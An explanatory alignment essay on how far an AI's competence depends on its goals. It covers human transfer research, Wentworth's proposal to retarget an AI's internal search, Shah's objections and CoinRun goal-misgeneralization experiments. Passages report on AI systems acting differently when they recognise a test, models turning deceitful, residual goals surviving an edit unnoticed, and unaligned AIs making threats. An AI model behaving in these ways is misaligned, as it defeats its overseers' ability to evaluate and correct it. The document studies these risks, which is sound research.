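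The assumption covers less than Xu needs for his chess engine. Christiano is concerned with resources that are useful for many goals, whereas an evaluation of which positions preserve pawns is useful for one. Even if the assumption held completely, the retargeted engine might still play badly. A commenter on the post uses the term in a sense closer to Xu's, to mean that a single AI is equally good at pursuing all the different things people might want from it. Such an AI would have no capability penalty for any of those goals.

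Christiano considers his assumption a good enough approximation to start from, though he doesn't think it is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people might know how to build very capable AIs but not ones that pursue what people want. If every capable AI pursued paperclips, building one would greatly help people who wanted paperclips and no one else.

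Several of his other doubts concern advantages that simple or ruthless goals might have over human ones. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release a plague, while humans can't make an equivalent threat because they need to stay alive. It can also take risks with the world that more cautious agents would refuse. AIs whose values are easy to state precisely may find it easier to agree on a compromise and act together. People also care about things besides the distant future. If they devote only a tenth of their resources to influencing it and the AI devotes everything, their share falls as much as if they were 10% as effective, and an AI with 1% of the resources gets about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. These handicaps don't come from learned heuristics, but we would have to weigh them against any penalty that entanglement imposed on the AI with the strange goal, and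 the AI with human values could have the larger penalty overall.

The researcher Wei Dai objected to the word "assumption". He thought Christiano was really recommending a goal, to develop AI so that humans could match any strategy an unaligned AI might use. That goal would be worth pursuing only if it were feasible and if flexible influence would get people most of what they really want. Christiano replied that he had meant an assumption made for the sake of argument, and that he would welcome a better name for the research goal. Wei Dai also pointed out that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and that an AI that deferred to their mistakes would do worse than one that didn't. Christiano answered that people could ask their AI to acquire flexible influence and keep them in control of it, without specifying how. This would help with strategies they couldn't have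 devised themselves, as long as they could trust the AI to carry them out.

Christiano also notes that a large majority needn't copy a minority's strategy, since it can often stop the minority from carrying it out. An AI with human values could be less efficient than its rivals and still be safe from them if its allies controlled enough of the world.

### When a penalised AI is superhuman or competitive

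In a simple model, a rival AI without the penalty is *H* times as capable as the best humans, the penalty divides capability by *k*, and the penalised AI has *A* times as many resources as its rival. If capability is proportional to resources, the penalised AI is superhuman when *AH*/*k* is greater than 1, and competitive when *A*/*k* is at least about 1.

| *H* | *k* | *A* | Compared with humans | Compared with the rival | Result |
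|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 10 | 20 | 2000 | 2 | Both |
| 1000 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | Superhuman but not competitive |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Competitive but not superhuman |
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Neither |

An AI can be competitive without being superhuman only while its rivals aren't superhuman either. As AIs in general pull further ahead of people, *H* rises, and an AI can have a larger penalty and still be superhuman. A higher *H* doesn't improve its chances against rivals, because that comparison doesn't depend on *H*. To compete, the AI needs more resources, a head start, or rivals with a similar penalty.

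Capability may not be proportional to resources, though. If the AI has lost a heuristic that made a deep search feasible, it could need far more than ten times the computing power to make up for a tenfold penalty. But if it has no rivals, perhaps because people have redirected or stopped the other AIs, it doesn't have to be competitive.

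## What research on human transfer of learning shows

Arguments about how large the penalty would be for an AI often use evidence from people, the best-studied general learners. Wentworth cited a colleague who coped with whatever job came up, and Xu pointed out that people are much better at seeking status than at making iron cubes. Psychologists have studied a related question for more than a century, which is how far people transfer what they learn in one setting to another. Their findings look contradictory because practice at one task usually does little for other tasks, yet some people learn almost anything faster than others do.

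### Practice at marking words

Educators have long hoped that school exercises improve pupils' general attention and accuracy. To test this, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had people practise marking every word on a page that had some feature, such as being a verb or containing both *e* and *s*. Before and after the practice, they timed the same people marking words with other features.

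In a study by Thorndike and Woodworth, one person, W, practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes. W's time fell by 30% and the number of errors halved. On other parts of speech, W's time fell by only 4%, and errors rose from 15 to 50. Even the 4% improvement may not have come from the practice, because eight people who took three of the study's other tests twice, without practising in between, got 5 to 14% faster. Another person, T, became 18% faster at verbs and 3% faster at other parts of speech, where T's errors fell from 15 to 4. Thorndike and Woodworth warned against reading much into any one record, since some pages were harder than others.

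Accuracy improved most on tests that shared a letter with the practice, such as marking words with *s* and *p* after practising on *e* and *s*. In the first article of the series, Woodworth and Thorndike concluded that practising one task improves another only where the two have identical elements, and that improving one skill may harm a similar one. If learned heuristics behave the same way, an agent's old skills will help with a new goal to the extent that the old and new goals share elements, and according to the convergence reply they share a great many.

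### Memory for chess positions

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were scrambled, the master did no better than the beginner. In later experiments with more players, masters kept only a small part of their advantage on scrambled boards. Masters remember real positions well because they recognise familiar groups of pieces, not because they have better memories in general.

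This is good evidence that expertise is narrow, but weak evidence that it depends on the expert's goal. The players had the same goal with both kinds of board. Scrambling removed the regularities that make positions easy to remember, so the result fits Wentworth's view that heuristics depend mainly on the environment. The goal matters indirectly, because the master learned those regularities from games in which both sides were trying to win. Someone who had spent twenty years trying to keep as many pawns as possible would have met different positions and learned to recognise different groups of pieces.

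Expertise can be narrow even within chess. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet (2009) gave expert players problems from openings they specialised in and from openings they didn't. On their own openings, the specialists performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger overall. Their goal was the same in every opening, so when skill drops after a change of goal, some of the drop may come from unfamiliar situations rather than from the new goal itself. More experience would make those situations familiar.

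### Training meant to improve general ability

Some training programmes are meant to improve people's thinking in general through practice at demanding activities such as chess, music, video games or exercises for working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined 14 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies, that covered 21,968 people in total.

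Sala and colleagues distinguish near transfer (for example, from one memory exercise to other memory tests) from far transfer (for example, from a memory exercise to reasoning or language). The table shows gains over control groups in standard deviations. The figures for far transfer come from *Cognitive training*, in which Gobet and Sala summarise the same analysis.

| | Before corrections | With active controls and a correction for publication bias |
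|---|---|---|
| Near transfer from working-memory training | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer, range across programmes | 0.04 to 0.19 | −0.03 to 0.02 |

An active control group does some other engaging and demanding activity, so its members have as much reason to expect improvement as the trained group does. The correction for publication bias accounts for journals' tendency to publish positive results. With both in place, near transfer shrinks but remains, while far transfer disappears. A near-transfer gain of 0.19 standard deviations puts the average trained person ahead of about 58% of the control group.

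The evidence on chess is thinner because few chess studies used active control groups. Those few suggest no far transfer either. The result for music is disputed. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of Sala and Gobet's data on musical training, argues that Sala and Gobet left near-transfer results out of the music comparisons but not out of the comparisons with active controls, and it finds a significant benefit. Single studies can't settle such disputes because they typically have only about 20 people per group. Sala and colleagues calculate that a study of that size can reliably detect only an effect of at least 0.8 or 0.9. Detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group.

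Transfer seems to fade gradually as tasks become less like the training. Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children* pools results from 2,375 children and finds that gains were proportional to how similar the test was to the training. *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults* likewise finds small, lasting gains on memory tasks and a very small, only marginally significant effect on reasoning.

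All these trials tested whether practice at one thing makes people more able in general. It seems not to, but people may still have a great deal of general ability that such practice doesn't increase. Sala and colleagues accept that some people excel in several fields, but think this is because those people take in knowledge better and faster than most, not because skill in one field carries over to the next.

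### Schooling

Education raises scores on a wide range of tests. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 142 estimates from more than 600,000 people. Intelligent children tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate the benefit. The meta-analysis used three kinds of study that try to avoid this bias.

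| Comparison | Gain in IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| People with similar scores when young but different amounts of later education | 1.2 |
| People before and after a law lengthened compulsory schooling | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 |

The estimates averaged 3.4 points, or a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The gains can also last. In the studies of changes in the law, people in their seventies had benefited at least as much as 18-year-olds. The studies of cutoff dates, which found the largest gains, tested only children, so nobody knows whether those gains last.

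A year of school is far longer and more varied than a typical training programme, which may explain why it does more. But it also teaches some of what the tests measure. In the studies of cutoff dates, scores rose by 6.2 points on tests of reading, arithmetic and other school subjects, compared with 3.8 on the rest. Most of the studies used separate tests of particular abilities, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't tell whether schooling had improved general ability or many particular skills. The difference matters for how an agent would cope with a strange goal, because a collection of particular skills, however large, helps only if the goal calls for some of them.

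### General ability at work

General mental ability is what people's scores on many mental tests have in common. For decades psychologists thought it was one of the best predictors of performance in almost any job. An influential 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put its correlation with job performance at 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), lowered the estimate to 0.31.

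They objected to a statistical correction. If a firm hires the half of its applicants who score highest on a test, the scores of those it hires vary much less than the scores of all the applicants, which makes the test look less useful than it was. Statisticians compensate by raising the correlation between test scores and job performance, in this case by about 67%. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees, whom the employer had usually chosen in some other way. These employees' scores vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so the right correction is usually below 10%. Earlier researchers had applied the large correction to both kinds of study.

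Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that the revision lowered the estimated validity of most predictors and changed their order.

| Predictor of job performance | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work itself | 0.54 | 0.33 |
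| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Measures tailored to a particular job now predict job performance better than general cognitive ability does. A newer meta-analysis, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), lowers the estimate for general ability again. It covers 40,740 people in studies from this century and finds a correlation of 0.22 with job performance.

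Defenders of general ability reply that most of these studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which reflect much besides skill. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, report correlations near 0.5 between general ability and performance when researchers observe people doing the work or a simulation of it. They also point out that tests of job knowledge correlate at about 0.5 with general ability, so an employer who uses one is unintentionally testing general ability in part. Scores on reasoning tests also correlated at 0.27 with how accurately people could shoot a handgun at a stationary target. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* adds that Sackett and colleagues did not account for job complexity. The dispute continued in 2025, when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues published *In defence of cognitive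 ability testing*.

But even the lowest figure doesn't mean that workers rely little on general ability. A correlation reflects differences between people, and workers in the same job may have become more alike. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, found a steep fall in 649 correlations from four periods, and attribute it to employers who demand degrees and so filter out many applicants before any test. Suppose performance is the sum of general ability and job-specific skill, which vary independently with standard deviations *σ<sub>G</sub>* and *σ<sub>S</sub>*. The correlation between general ability and performance is then

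$$r=\frac{\sigma_G}{\sqrt{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_S^2}}$$

If *σ<sub>G</sub>* is 1 and *σ<sub>S</sub>* is 2, the correlation is 0.45. If degree requirements halve the spread of general ability, the correlation falls to 0.24, even though each remaining worker uses general ability as much as before. If all workers had equal general ability, it would be zero.

A high correlation also wouldn't show that people use the same heuristics in different jobs, because able people may just learn each job's heuristics faster. Cucina and Hayes favour a similar explanation, that ability matters largely because it helps people acquire job knowledge. In the cost model, an agent that learns one goal after another likewise combines general learning ability with specific heuristics.

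### Why the findings seem to conflict

Much of the conflict goes away once we ask what changed between the learning and the test. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci (2002) proposed nine dimensions for describing this. Three concern what people learn and how researchers test it: whether the skill is a fixed procedure or a broad principle, whether the test measures speed, accuracy or a better approach, and whether people have to realise for themselves that the skill applies. The other six concern the context: the field of knowledge, place, time since learning, purpose, social setting and form of the task, such as speaking or writing.

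Two studies described as measuring far transfer can therefore have little in common. A reasoning test taken the week after memory training is far from the training in the skill it requires but close in time. In the studies of education that controlled for earlier scores, the two tests were 53 years apart on average, but the later test still used questions much like the ones people meet at school, so it was close on other dimensions. The research on job performance doesn't measure transfer in this sense, because it compares different people and doesn't follow what one person learned.

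John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz (1999) thought most transfer research measured the wrong thing. It usually tests people on a problem they have to solve at once without help, whereas people outside the laboratory can ask questions, look things up and try again. They proposed testing how well earlier learning prepares people to learn something new. In one study they describe, ten-year-olds and college students had to plan how to save the bald eagle from extinction. Neither group produced a good plan, so on the usual test the students' extra years of education had achieved little. But when the researchers asked both groups what they would want to find out, the children asked mostly about individual eagles, such as what they eat, and the students asked about the habitats eagles need, so the students were better prepared to learn how to solve the problem.

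Thorndike and Woodworth noted from the start that their experiments measured how well people did after practice, not how fast they could improve, and that practice might speed up improvement without raising the performance they measured. The speed of improvement matters more for an agent with time to practise for a new goal, and people look much better by that measure.

### Changing a task and changing a final goal

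Almost none of this research changes people's final goals. A volunteer who switches from marking verbs to marking prepositions has a new task, but still wants to be helpful, earn the fee or finish and go home. A cook who becomes a bus driver has new instrumental goals and probably the same final ones. Barnett and Ceci's dimension of purpose doesn't cover final goals either. It distinguishes doing arithmetic for an exam from doing it in a shop, and the same person may do both on the same day without any change in final goals.

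Experiments on new tasks support part of Yudkowsky's argument about people who make paperclips for pay. An atheist can restore a church well, and a bookkeeper with no interest in shoes can keep accurate accounts for a shoe shop. People can evidently become good at producing something without wanting it for its own sake, so the skill doesn't depend on a particular final goal.

These experiments are a poorer guide to the effects of changing an agent's final goal. The cook who learns to drive a bus keeps her final goals, so she can still rely on the heuristics tied to them. She is embarrassed by bad work, curious about the route and frightened of a crash, and these reactions help her learn. An agent with a new final goal might lose some of these reactions or be misled by them. Research on new tasks therefore probably underestimates how much harder learning would be with a new final goal, although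 an agent that wanted the result for its own sake would have fewer distractions.

People's final goals sometimes change, for example when they have a child or join a religion. New parents can cook and drive much as before, but they start to notice steep stairs and hot pans. This suggests that most competence survives a change in goals, while habits of attention change. But the evidence is anecdotal, and the change in goals is only partial, since new parents still want friends, comfort and respect. It would be unethical to test this directly by giving volunteers an arbitrary final goal.

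The example of Wentworth's colleague has the same limitation. His dozen jobs also included building a prototype of an office, dealing with complaints from neighbours during a party, and choosing whom to try out from hundreds of job applicants. Wentworth, who used some of the results himself, says the colleague did a decent job. The jobs draw on very different fields of knowledge, but they share much of their context and call for similar skills, such as writing to people, judging what they will accept and meeting deadlines. A specialist would also do better than a decent job, and an organisation is likely to give such varied work to someone unusually good at it. Above all, the colleague presumably had much the same reasons for doing all twelve jobs. The example shows that one person can plan for many instrumental goals without years of practice at each, but it doesn't show whether someone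 could redirect the search in a human brain towards a new final goal.

Xu's comparison between seeking status and making iron cubes is also hard to interpret. He is right that general intelligence doesn't make people equally good at everything (he says they also seem much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go), but the comparison with status mixes several causes. Evolution prepared people to care about status, they practise seeking it from childhood, and they get daily feedback from other people. Hardly anyone has practised making iron cubes like this. Most people also want status for its own sake but would make cubes only for some other reason. To find out how much the final goal matters, we would have to compare people who had practised cube-making equally and differed only in whether they wanted cubes for their own sake.

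### From people to AI

Research on humans can show what a general learner might be like, but it can't tell us how much capability an AI would lose when pursuing goals its heuristics weren't learned for. It does show that a mind with narrow expertise can still become competent at an enormous range of tasks. Someone who argues that entangled heuristics confine a capable agent to a few goals has to explain why an AI would be less adaptable than a person, or why heuristics would limit which final goals it can pursue when they don't limit which tasks it can learn.

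Sala and colleagues regard the failure of trained skills to generalise as a constant feature of human cognition. There is less reason to expect it in AI. Even a schoolchild has years of varied experience before starting chess lessons or memory exercises, which then take up a tiny part of the child's life. Developers train a language model on an enormous variety of tasks from the beginning, which is more like schooling than like chess lessons, and they can also make the model larger. If an AI's general ability can grow in ways that a person's can't, the failure of training to improve people's general ability is weak evidence about AI. The results of the chess experiments seem more likely to apply to AI, because any learner with limited resources has reason to store the patterns it encounters most often.

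People and AIs also differ in how long they have to learn. Sala and colleagues note that becoming an expert is demanding and that few people manage it in more than one field. A fifty-year-old may not have enough years left to master a second profession. Many copies of an AI can practise at once, and when one has learned a skill, a developer can copy the result. An amount of relearning that is out of reach for a person could therefore be a minor obstacle for an AI, provided that the new goal offers enough feedback to learn from.

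Everyone in these studies, child or adult, already had final goals and years of learned heuristics. The research therefore concerns a mild kind of runtime switching, in which only the task changed. Nobody has raised a person from birth to have an unusual final goal, such as making paperclips, and then compared their abilities with everyone else's. Developers can run such experiments on artificial agents by training some for an unusual goal from the start and switching others to it later.

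## Giving a trained system's search a new target

Developers can give an AI a new goal by retraining it, but with good enough tools they might be able to edit the goal directly. John Wentworth proposed this in his 2022 post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, which prompted Mark Xu's example of Stockfish. His strategy, "Just Retarget the Search", is meant to align AIs with what people intend. It works only if an AI's goal can be separated from the skills that serve it. If the two are badly entangled, the edit could produce an AI that has the right goal but is bad at achieving it.

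### What Wentworth proposed

Interpretability researchers try to understand how trained networks work internally. Someone pointed out to Wentworth that people with complicated alignment schemes often say their schemes would work much better with great interpretability tools. He argued that anyone with such tools could skip the schemes and align the AI directly.

Wentworth assumes that the AI has developed a general-purpose search that it can reuse for many goals. He takes this assumption from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which analyses mesa-optimisation, where a trained model is itself an optimiser. He also assumes a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says roughly that different minds trained in the same world end up with much the same concepts. If so, the AI will have an internal concept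 of something that people would want it to aim at. His candidates include human values, what the user intends, and corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to let people correct it.

Suppose developers reward a customer-service AI for solving problems, but it ends up optimizing for short conversations because most of the problems it solved in training were quick ones. Following Wentworth's plan, they would find the AI's concept of what the customer wants and its search process, then rewire the search to target that concept. They wouldn't have to define what customers want, because the AI would already have learned the concept.

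Wentworth thinks developers would probably have to compose the target in the AI's internal language, since no single concept may match it. He guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values". He also expects that developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, even while it was only partly formed, so that a misaligned AI didn't emerge first. Early retargeting should also reduce entanglement, because the AI would learn its later heuristics while already pursuing the intended goal. But if the rewards still favoured short conversations, training would go on producing heuristics for keeping them short.

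### The problem it removes and the problem it leaves

Outer alignment means choosing the right goal for an AI, and inner alignment means getting the AI to adopt that goal. The customer-service AI is a failure of inner alignment, since its developers rewarded the right thing but it learned a different goal. Wentworth says that retargeting eliminates the inner problem because people set the goal themselves. He considers this the main reason to take the idea seriously, because he thinks most other proposals only move the hard part of alignment somewhere less visible.

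The claim is too strong if heuristics can encode separate goals. After the edit, the AI's planner would aim at what customers want, but its stored estimates might still rate shorter conversations higher. An AI that relied on those estimates for most of its decisions would behave much as before. To eliminate the inner problem, developers would have to change everything in the network that works like a goal.

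Retargeting doesn't help with choosing the target. Wentworth doubted the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous, and he wanted one that would fail gracefully. He also wanted the AI to be competent enough to keep its target when its understanding of the world changed. These wishes conflict, since a more competent AI can do more damage with a slightly wrong target. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, he says he stopped expecting the most likely path to success to involve targeting human values directly, but that this hardly changed which research he thought was needed.

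### Shah on where plans come from

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that retargeting was an interesting baseline, but he preferred the complicated schemes, partly because they can use poor interpretability tools. In one such scheme, called debate, two AIs argue against each other. A debater that can show only which neurons are active might still reveal that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. The same tool would be useless for retargeting, because it wouldn't show where the opponent's goal was stored or how to change it.

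His other reason was that he didn't expect the AIs that matter to contain a retargetable search. He gave the idea a low probability to begin with, because it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, which people know little about. He also thought search was too slow, and he argued that most of an AI's intelligence lies in which plans it proposes.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much an AI can gain by choosing among its proposals. Suppose the proposals' value for its new goal is normally distributed, and the AI can judge each one perfectly. The table shows how far the best proposal should exceed the average.

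| Plans compared | Advantage of the best plan, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

If heuristics learned for the new goal would improve the average proposal by 1.5 standard deviations, an AI with the old heuristics can make up the difference by comparing ten plans and picking the best, but if they would improve it by five, the AI has to compare more than a million. Shah's argument is therefore stronger the more an AI's proposals depend on the goal its heuristics were learned for.

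Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be thinking of blind guessing, and reminded him of A*, the heuristic search in the maze example. Shah thought A* made retargeting harder because developers would have to replace the heuristic as well as the goal, and it was unclear how they would do so even if they knew exactly which goal they wanted. Wentworth answered that relaxation would supply heuristics that depend mostly on the environment. To make progress, they had to agree on what kind of AI they were discussing.

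### The outermost call

Shah described two designs. In one, the whole AI is a search with a single fixed goal. He saw no reason for such a search to be general-purpose, because training would fill it with heuristics that worked only for that goal. In the other, search is a tool that the rest of the AI uses. The AI chooses a useful subgoal, passes it to the search along with a heuristic, and acts on the plan the search returns. Shah thought retargeting might fail here too, because the parts that choose the subgoals would be the ones that needed aligning.

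Wentworth had in mind something like the design with search as a tool, but with the search doing more of the work. The search would generate its own heuristics or take them from a standard library of general ones, and it would produce many of its subgoals by calling itself on parts of the problem.

This puzzled Shah, because a search that constantly receives new goals has no single goal to replace. He asked whether Wentworth wanted to replace whatever part of the AI chose the goals with a fixed concept of human values. He also asked why, if an AI could still function after that, training hadn't already put a fixed concept of reward there.

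Wentworth answered that developers should retarget only the search's "outermost call". Suppose an AI is planning a conference. The goal of the outermost call is to hold the conference. To plan for that, the search calls itself to find a venue, and that call makes another to compare train times. If developers replaced the goal in every call with human welfare, the AI could no longer compare train times. If they replace only the outermost goal, the search can generate whatever subgoals the new goal needs. With three subgoals for every goal and four levels below the top, developers have to change the goal of only one call out of 121 (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81).

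The search still needs a way to divide the new goal into subproblems. An AI that has planned hundreds of conferences may have learned to start with the venue, which doesn't help it write a textbook. If the first division is bad, all the work on the subproblems is wasted, however well the AI solves each one. Wentworth's design avoids this only if its methods for dividing problems are as general as its methods for solving them.

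He didn't directly answer the question about reward, but a plausible reply is that training keeps whatever earns reward, and an AI that works out its outermost goal afresh for each task could earn as much as one with a fixed concept of reward. Training would then not favor the fixed concept, even if an AI could function well with one.

Shah accepted that a trained AI might have this structure. He hadn't been thinking about searches that call themselves, and he agreed that his argument about efficiency didn't clearly apply here. He saw no very strong reason why retargeting such an AI should fail, though he wasn't sure where it would keep its concepts, which could cause further trouble. He still expected real AIs to be much more closely tuned to what they were trained on, with search playing only a small part.

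### Whether anyone could retarget a person

Shah also expected that people could not retarget the search in an adult human, even if they could read and edit the brain. Wentworth expected that they could, and cited a colleague who had done a dozen varied jobs as evidence that human search is retargetable. But he said most people seldom use this search and mostly act on stored answers, so a person whose search had a fixed target would pursue that target single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal human.

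The same disagreement came up again under *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth's annual account of his research, in comments that ran into 2026. One commenter thought that a mind's values are spread messily across the whole of it, so giving it a precise new set would be about as hard as writing a new mind. The commenter imagined editing someone to prove the Riemann hypothesis (then an open problem in mathematics), print the proof on every planet in the galaxy, and then destroy all intelligent life. The commenter thought that a century or so of neuroscience and philosophy might make it possible to get a person to work on a mathematical problem for ten minutes, but that the person's habits, principles and other drives would then take over again. Minds can search for ways to achieve a temporary goal, but the commenter did not think this showed that they have a slot for an ultimate one.

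Another commenter pointed out that people can imagine having completely different goals and make plans for them that aren't much worse than their usual plans. This suggests that planning is nearly independent of final goals, at least over short periods. If an edit could start this process and keep it running, that alone would redirect a lot of ability.

The critic replied with a more modest test, in which someone will spend fifty years alone on an island with plenty of supplies, and an editor wants them to devote much of that time to a particular problem in number theory. Sooner or later they will ask why they are working on it. The editor can't just remove the tendency to ask such questions, because a mathematician also needs it to decide which special cases or related problems are worth studying. False memories of a promised reward might work, but offering a real reward would usually be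 simpler. Making the person fascinated by the problem seems feasible if they already know the field, but much harder if the problem means nothing to them.

After a few hours of thinking, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about long-term retargeting towards well-defined research problems, if losing about an order of magnitude of effort was acceptable. A loss of that size would make retargeting harder but not impossible, and some developers would accept it. But the critic thought human values would be a much harder target, partly because the edit would have to keep working however much the AI developed afterwards.

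The island example also separates two things that entanglement could damage: the mathematician's skills and their focus on the assigned problem. The skills, which the editor wants to use, survive the edit. But the same habits of curiosity that make the person good at mathematics also lead them away from the assigned problem. Retargeting could therefore fail even if every heuristic was useful for the new goal, because some of those heuristics might keep leading the system to reconsider what to do.

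### What retargeting needs under each view

If the convergence reply is right that most competence is goal-general, developers need little more than the edit. The customer-service AI would already know how to diagnose a fault and explain a refund, and after the edit it would use those skills for the customer's benefit. Someone who stole the AI to give it a harmful target would also need little more than the edit.

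On the view that entanglement only makes a new goal harder to install, the edit is just the first step. The AI would have lost some useful heuristics and kept some misleading ones, so developers would have to train it further, using feedback suited to the new goal. They could easily get this feedback by asking customers whether their problems had been solved. The AI might help, since it would now have a reason to correct its own bad habits, but it could correct only the ones it noticed.

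The limit reading allows for two kinds of failure. The AI might accept the new goal but never become good at pursuing it, leaving developers with a disappointing product. Or its old goal might survive in its heuristics and keep guiding most of what it did. This would be more dangerous, because the developers would find the intended concept set as the search's target and conclude that they had fixed the AI.

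Entanglement also threatens the assumption about concepts. An AI's world model may leave out distinctions that its training never required. If an AI had only needed a rough idea of what customers want, it would have only a rough idea to aim at, and aiming its search at that idea wouldn't make the idea more precise.

Retargeting is only one way of producing runtime orthogonality, so even if it failed completely, developers might still be able to train an AI for the intended goal. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested, as a fallback, that if developers could find the search and identify its target, they could restart training with changes that steer the AI towards the goal they wanted. They might not have to finish each training run, because the goal could become visible and stable early. The heuristics would then develop around the new goal, which would address Xu's objection about specialised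 heuristics and Shah's about proposals.

This fallback needs a very accurate tool for reading the goal. Suppose one attempt in five produces the intended goal, and the tool accepts all of these and rejects 90% of the others. Out of 100 attempts, the developers would accept 20 good ones and 8 bad ones, so about 29% of the AIs they accepted would have the wrong goal. If the tool rejected 99% of the bad attempts, about 4% would. If the goal became visible after a tenth of the training, the developers could stop rejected attempts at that point. With the less accurate tool, they would then need about 3.6 attempts on average, which would take 1.26 times as much computation as a single full run. In this example, misreading the goal is a much more serious problem than the extra computation.

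Both methods fail if the AI has no search to find. Wentworth responded that such an AI might not be very dangerous, if dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search. This hope is reasonable for AIs that would have to devise long plans in situations unlike their training, but it is less reassuring for an AI that has learned thousands of specialised skills, including how to break into computers, and uses them without much planning. Shah evidently didn't share the hope, since he expected the systems that matter to lack such a search and still thought they needed aligning.

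### Views in 2025 and 2026

Wentworth's plan at the end of 2025 still ended with looking through an AI's concepts for a good target and retargeting the search, though he called this a median plan among many possible ones. He had explained in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) that retargeting depends on many different systems developing general-purpose search, and on a reliable translation between an AI's concepts and people's. He thought existing methods for editing networks weren't robust enough, because researchers treat parts that are easy to measure, such as single neurons, as the network's units of meaning, when they should discover which units it uses. By the end of 2025, he considered how networks represent the structure of the world a wide-open question.

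After OpenAI introduced its o-series, models that reason at length before answering, Shah also remained seriously doubtful that the first transformative AIs would have an explicitly represented goal that people could retarget, and he was uncertain about later superintelligences. He agreed that people can redirect such models by changing the prompt or the program that evaluates their answers. But he thought that if this kept working up to superintelligence, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem. Retargeting is meant for an AI that has acquired a goal its developers didn't choose, and a prompt may not change that goal.

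Some interpretability researchers have meanwhile become less ambitious. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, the speaker explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Wentworth's plan would require something close to complete reverse-engineering. One influence on the team was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had seemed perfectly aligned in misalignment tests because it recognised that they were tests. Finding this out didn't require locating the model's goals, so it is an example of the partial understanding that Shah wanted alignment schemes to be able to use.

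Some evidence suggests that language models plan internally. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studies models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and finds that larger ones are better at planning. A model about to write "accountant", for example, may represent that word in advance and therefore write "an" instead of "a". This makes it more plausible that capable models contain some kind of search, but choosing an article to fit the next noun is far from having an outermost goal that someone could replace. *Searching for Goals*, inspired by Wentworth's proposal, looked for such a goal in a small game-playing agent. It found reflexes that could be at least partly retargeted, but no retargetable long-term planning.

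## Experiments that change the goals of trained networks

In several studies, including *Searching for Goals*, researchers changed what a trained network pursues or discovered that it pursued something they hadn't intended. In some of these studies, changing one value changed others too. For example, a language model that learns one bad habit may also become callous and deceitful. This shows that goals are entangled with each other, but the model may still be as good at mathematics as before. Only a loss of skill could show that goals are entangled with competence, and even that can have other causes, such as clumsy training.

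### Agents that kept their skills and missed the goal

The early experiments used small game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently.

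In another of their games, agents used keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. They trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in levels with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The agents had come to treat collecting keys, an instrumental goal, much like a final goal.

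The CoinRun agents had two learned parts with different goals. The actor, which chooses the moves, headed right. The critic, which estimates how promising a situation is, gave its highest estimates to positions beside the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agents ran through it and kept going all 114 times they reached it. Correcting only one of these parts would have left the other with its own wrong goal, which is a problem for proposals to retarget a network by editing its planner.

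Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and later work also found fairly easy remedies. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline agent, which got it 55.50% of the time. A modified agent that kept learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards, went back for the coin.

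The networks in these experiments stayed competent because running to a coin and running to the end of a level take the same skills. This fits the convergence reply, but few pairs of goals are so similar.

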